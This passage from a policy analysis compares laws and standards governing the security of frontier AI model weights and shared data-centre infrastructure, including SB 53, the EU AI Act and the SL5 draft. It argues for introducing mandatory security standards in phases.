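California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. A company with modest security could comply by describing it accurately and keeping to it.

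SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Theft of weights or unauthorised access to them counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might never have to report that a foreign intelligence service had quietly copied its model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places broadly similar duties on large developers.

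The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. For a developer that rents servers, this duty extends to the data centres that house them.

The accompanying Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it must say which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders not working for a state, such as criminals. Its measures include encrypting stored weights, controlling physical access to data centres, and using confidential computing where technically possible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused but must still comply with the Act.

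The security duties in all these laws mainly concern the model. A user whose prompt leaks through a shared cache would have to rely on privacy law or the service contract.

Developers' commitments can be vague, as the SL2 pledge quoted earlier shows. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues say that listing people as contributors doesn't imply that those people endorse all of it. Taking part also doesn't commit either company to SL5.

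The table compares the main instruments as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it covers | Co-tenants | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson | Nobody, unless contracts adopt it | Weights and inference data | Describes the risks; few specific remedies | Draft; comments closed |
| RAND's SL3 controls | Nobody, unless adopted | Weights | Aimed at criminals and insiders | Published August 2026 |
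| SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues | Nobody, unless adopted | Weights, research, inputs and outputs | Keeps outsiders off the network | First draft |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it | Weights and inference data | Isolation on shared accelerators | Published 2026 |
| FedRAMP High | Cloud services for US agencies | Agency data, including prompts | Covers shared memory; no covert-channel test | In force |
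| Impact Level 5 | Cloud services for the US military | Sensitive military data, including prompts | Separation from non-federal tenants | In force |
| Section 1513 | Defense Department; suppliers through contracts | AI systems, including weights | Depends on contract terms | Law since December 2025 |
| Customer identification | US cloud companies | Access to computing power | Operator would identify its tenants | Effectively dead |
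| January 2025 weights rule | Companies storing certain weights | Weights | Separate servers | Abandoned |
| Chinese equipment restriction | Equipment sellers | Both, indirectly | None | Shelved |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Mainly weights | No specific rule | In force; from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable models; code binds signatories | Mainly weights | No specific rule | In force |

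### The case for mandatory standards

Besides correcting developers' underinvestment, compulsory standards would help customers, who can't see most of what they are paying for. A tenant can't tell whether the operator clears a GPU's memory after use, so an operator that does may struggle to charge more than one that doesn't. IAPS argues that a common standard would let companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers.

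Some measures also take too long to put in place once a crisis has begun. The SL5 draft focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan these years in advance. New security features in accelerators take years to develop, and a developer can't add them to chips it has already bought. If governments wait for a confirmed theft before setting requirements, the sites for the next few generations of models may already be in use.

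Cost is a weaker objection to some measures than to others. An operator can clear memory or keep a register of tenants without redesigning its data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that even a three-month delay to a 100-megawatt site would cost less than 2 per cent of its value. SL5 would be far more expensive, since a developer would need separate facilities for its most sensitive models and couldn't use them to serve the public. Requiring SL5 of small companies that run open models would make them pay heavily to protect weights that anyone can download.

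Standards take time to write and to follow. NIST's draft will lead to guidelines for the computing environment, and the rest of the site will be covered separately. A government that waited for the full set could leave data centres without specific requirements for years. Mondaq's article advises companies to press NIST for flexibility in how they meet its recommendations. Flexibility could help good operators adopt better methods, but it could also make the requirements so loose that almost any data centre would pass.

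The objection to standardising too early is stronger, because researchers are still finding out which forms of isolation work. If a government had required every tenant on a shared GPU to have its own MIG partition, operators could have complied by using H100 chips, but *Behind Bars* later showed that those partitions leak. The rule might even have made security worse if operators had stopped looking for other leaks once they complied.

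A rule could instead limit the result, for example by setting a maximum rate at which two tenants can signal to each other. Such a limit would still make sense when chips change, but somebody would have to find and measure the channels, and a test can show only that the testers found no channel that exceeds the limit. NIST's neglected control on covert channels would be a reasonable starting point for the rule.

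Some parts of the SL5 draft are not ready to become law. The draft requires developers to screen all incoming data for content designed to manipulate their models, but acknowledges that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A law that required this screening to succeed would punish companies for failing to solve an open research problem.

IAPS proposes introducing standards in phases, starting with current best practice and adding protection against capable states later. This is more convincing than waiting for a complete standard or imposing SL5 now. The first phase could require operators to clear memory between tenants, tell customers who else has access to their servers or floor, and report thefts of weights even if no one is hurt. None of these requirements depends on a particular chip design. Shah and Feldman would add minimum standards for entering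 the building, screening staff and checking hardware.

Someone would also have to check that companies comply. RAND examined how governments enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, and identified leadership as one foundation of a successful system. Frontier AI would be harder to inspect in one respect, because operators replace chips and software much faster than a power company replaces a reactor. An annual inspection could miss several versions of the serving software.

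An American requirement would also have limited reach: even if it applied to American operators wherever they worked, it could cover only about half of the foreign investment in Richardson and colleagues' data. For most of the rest, the US government would need export licences or agreements with other governments. Export licences for chips could cover many of those sites for now, since every AI project for which the study had GPU information used American designs.
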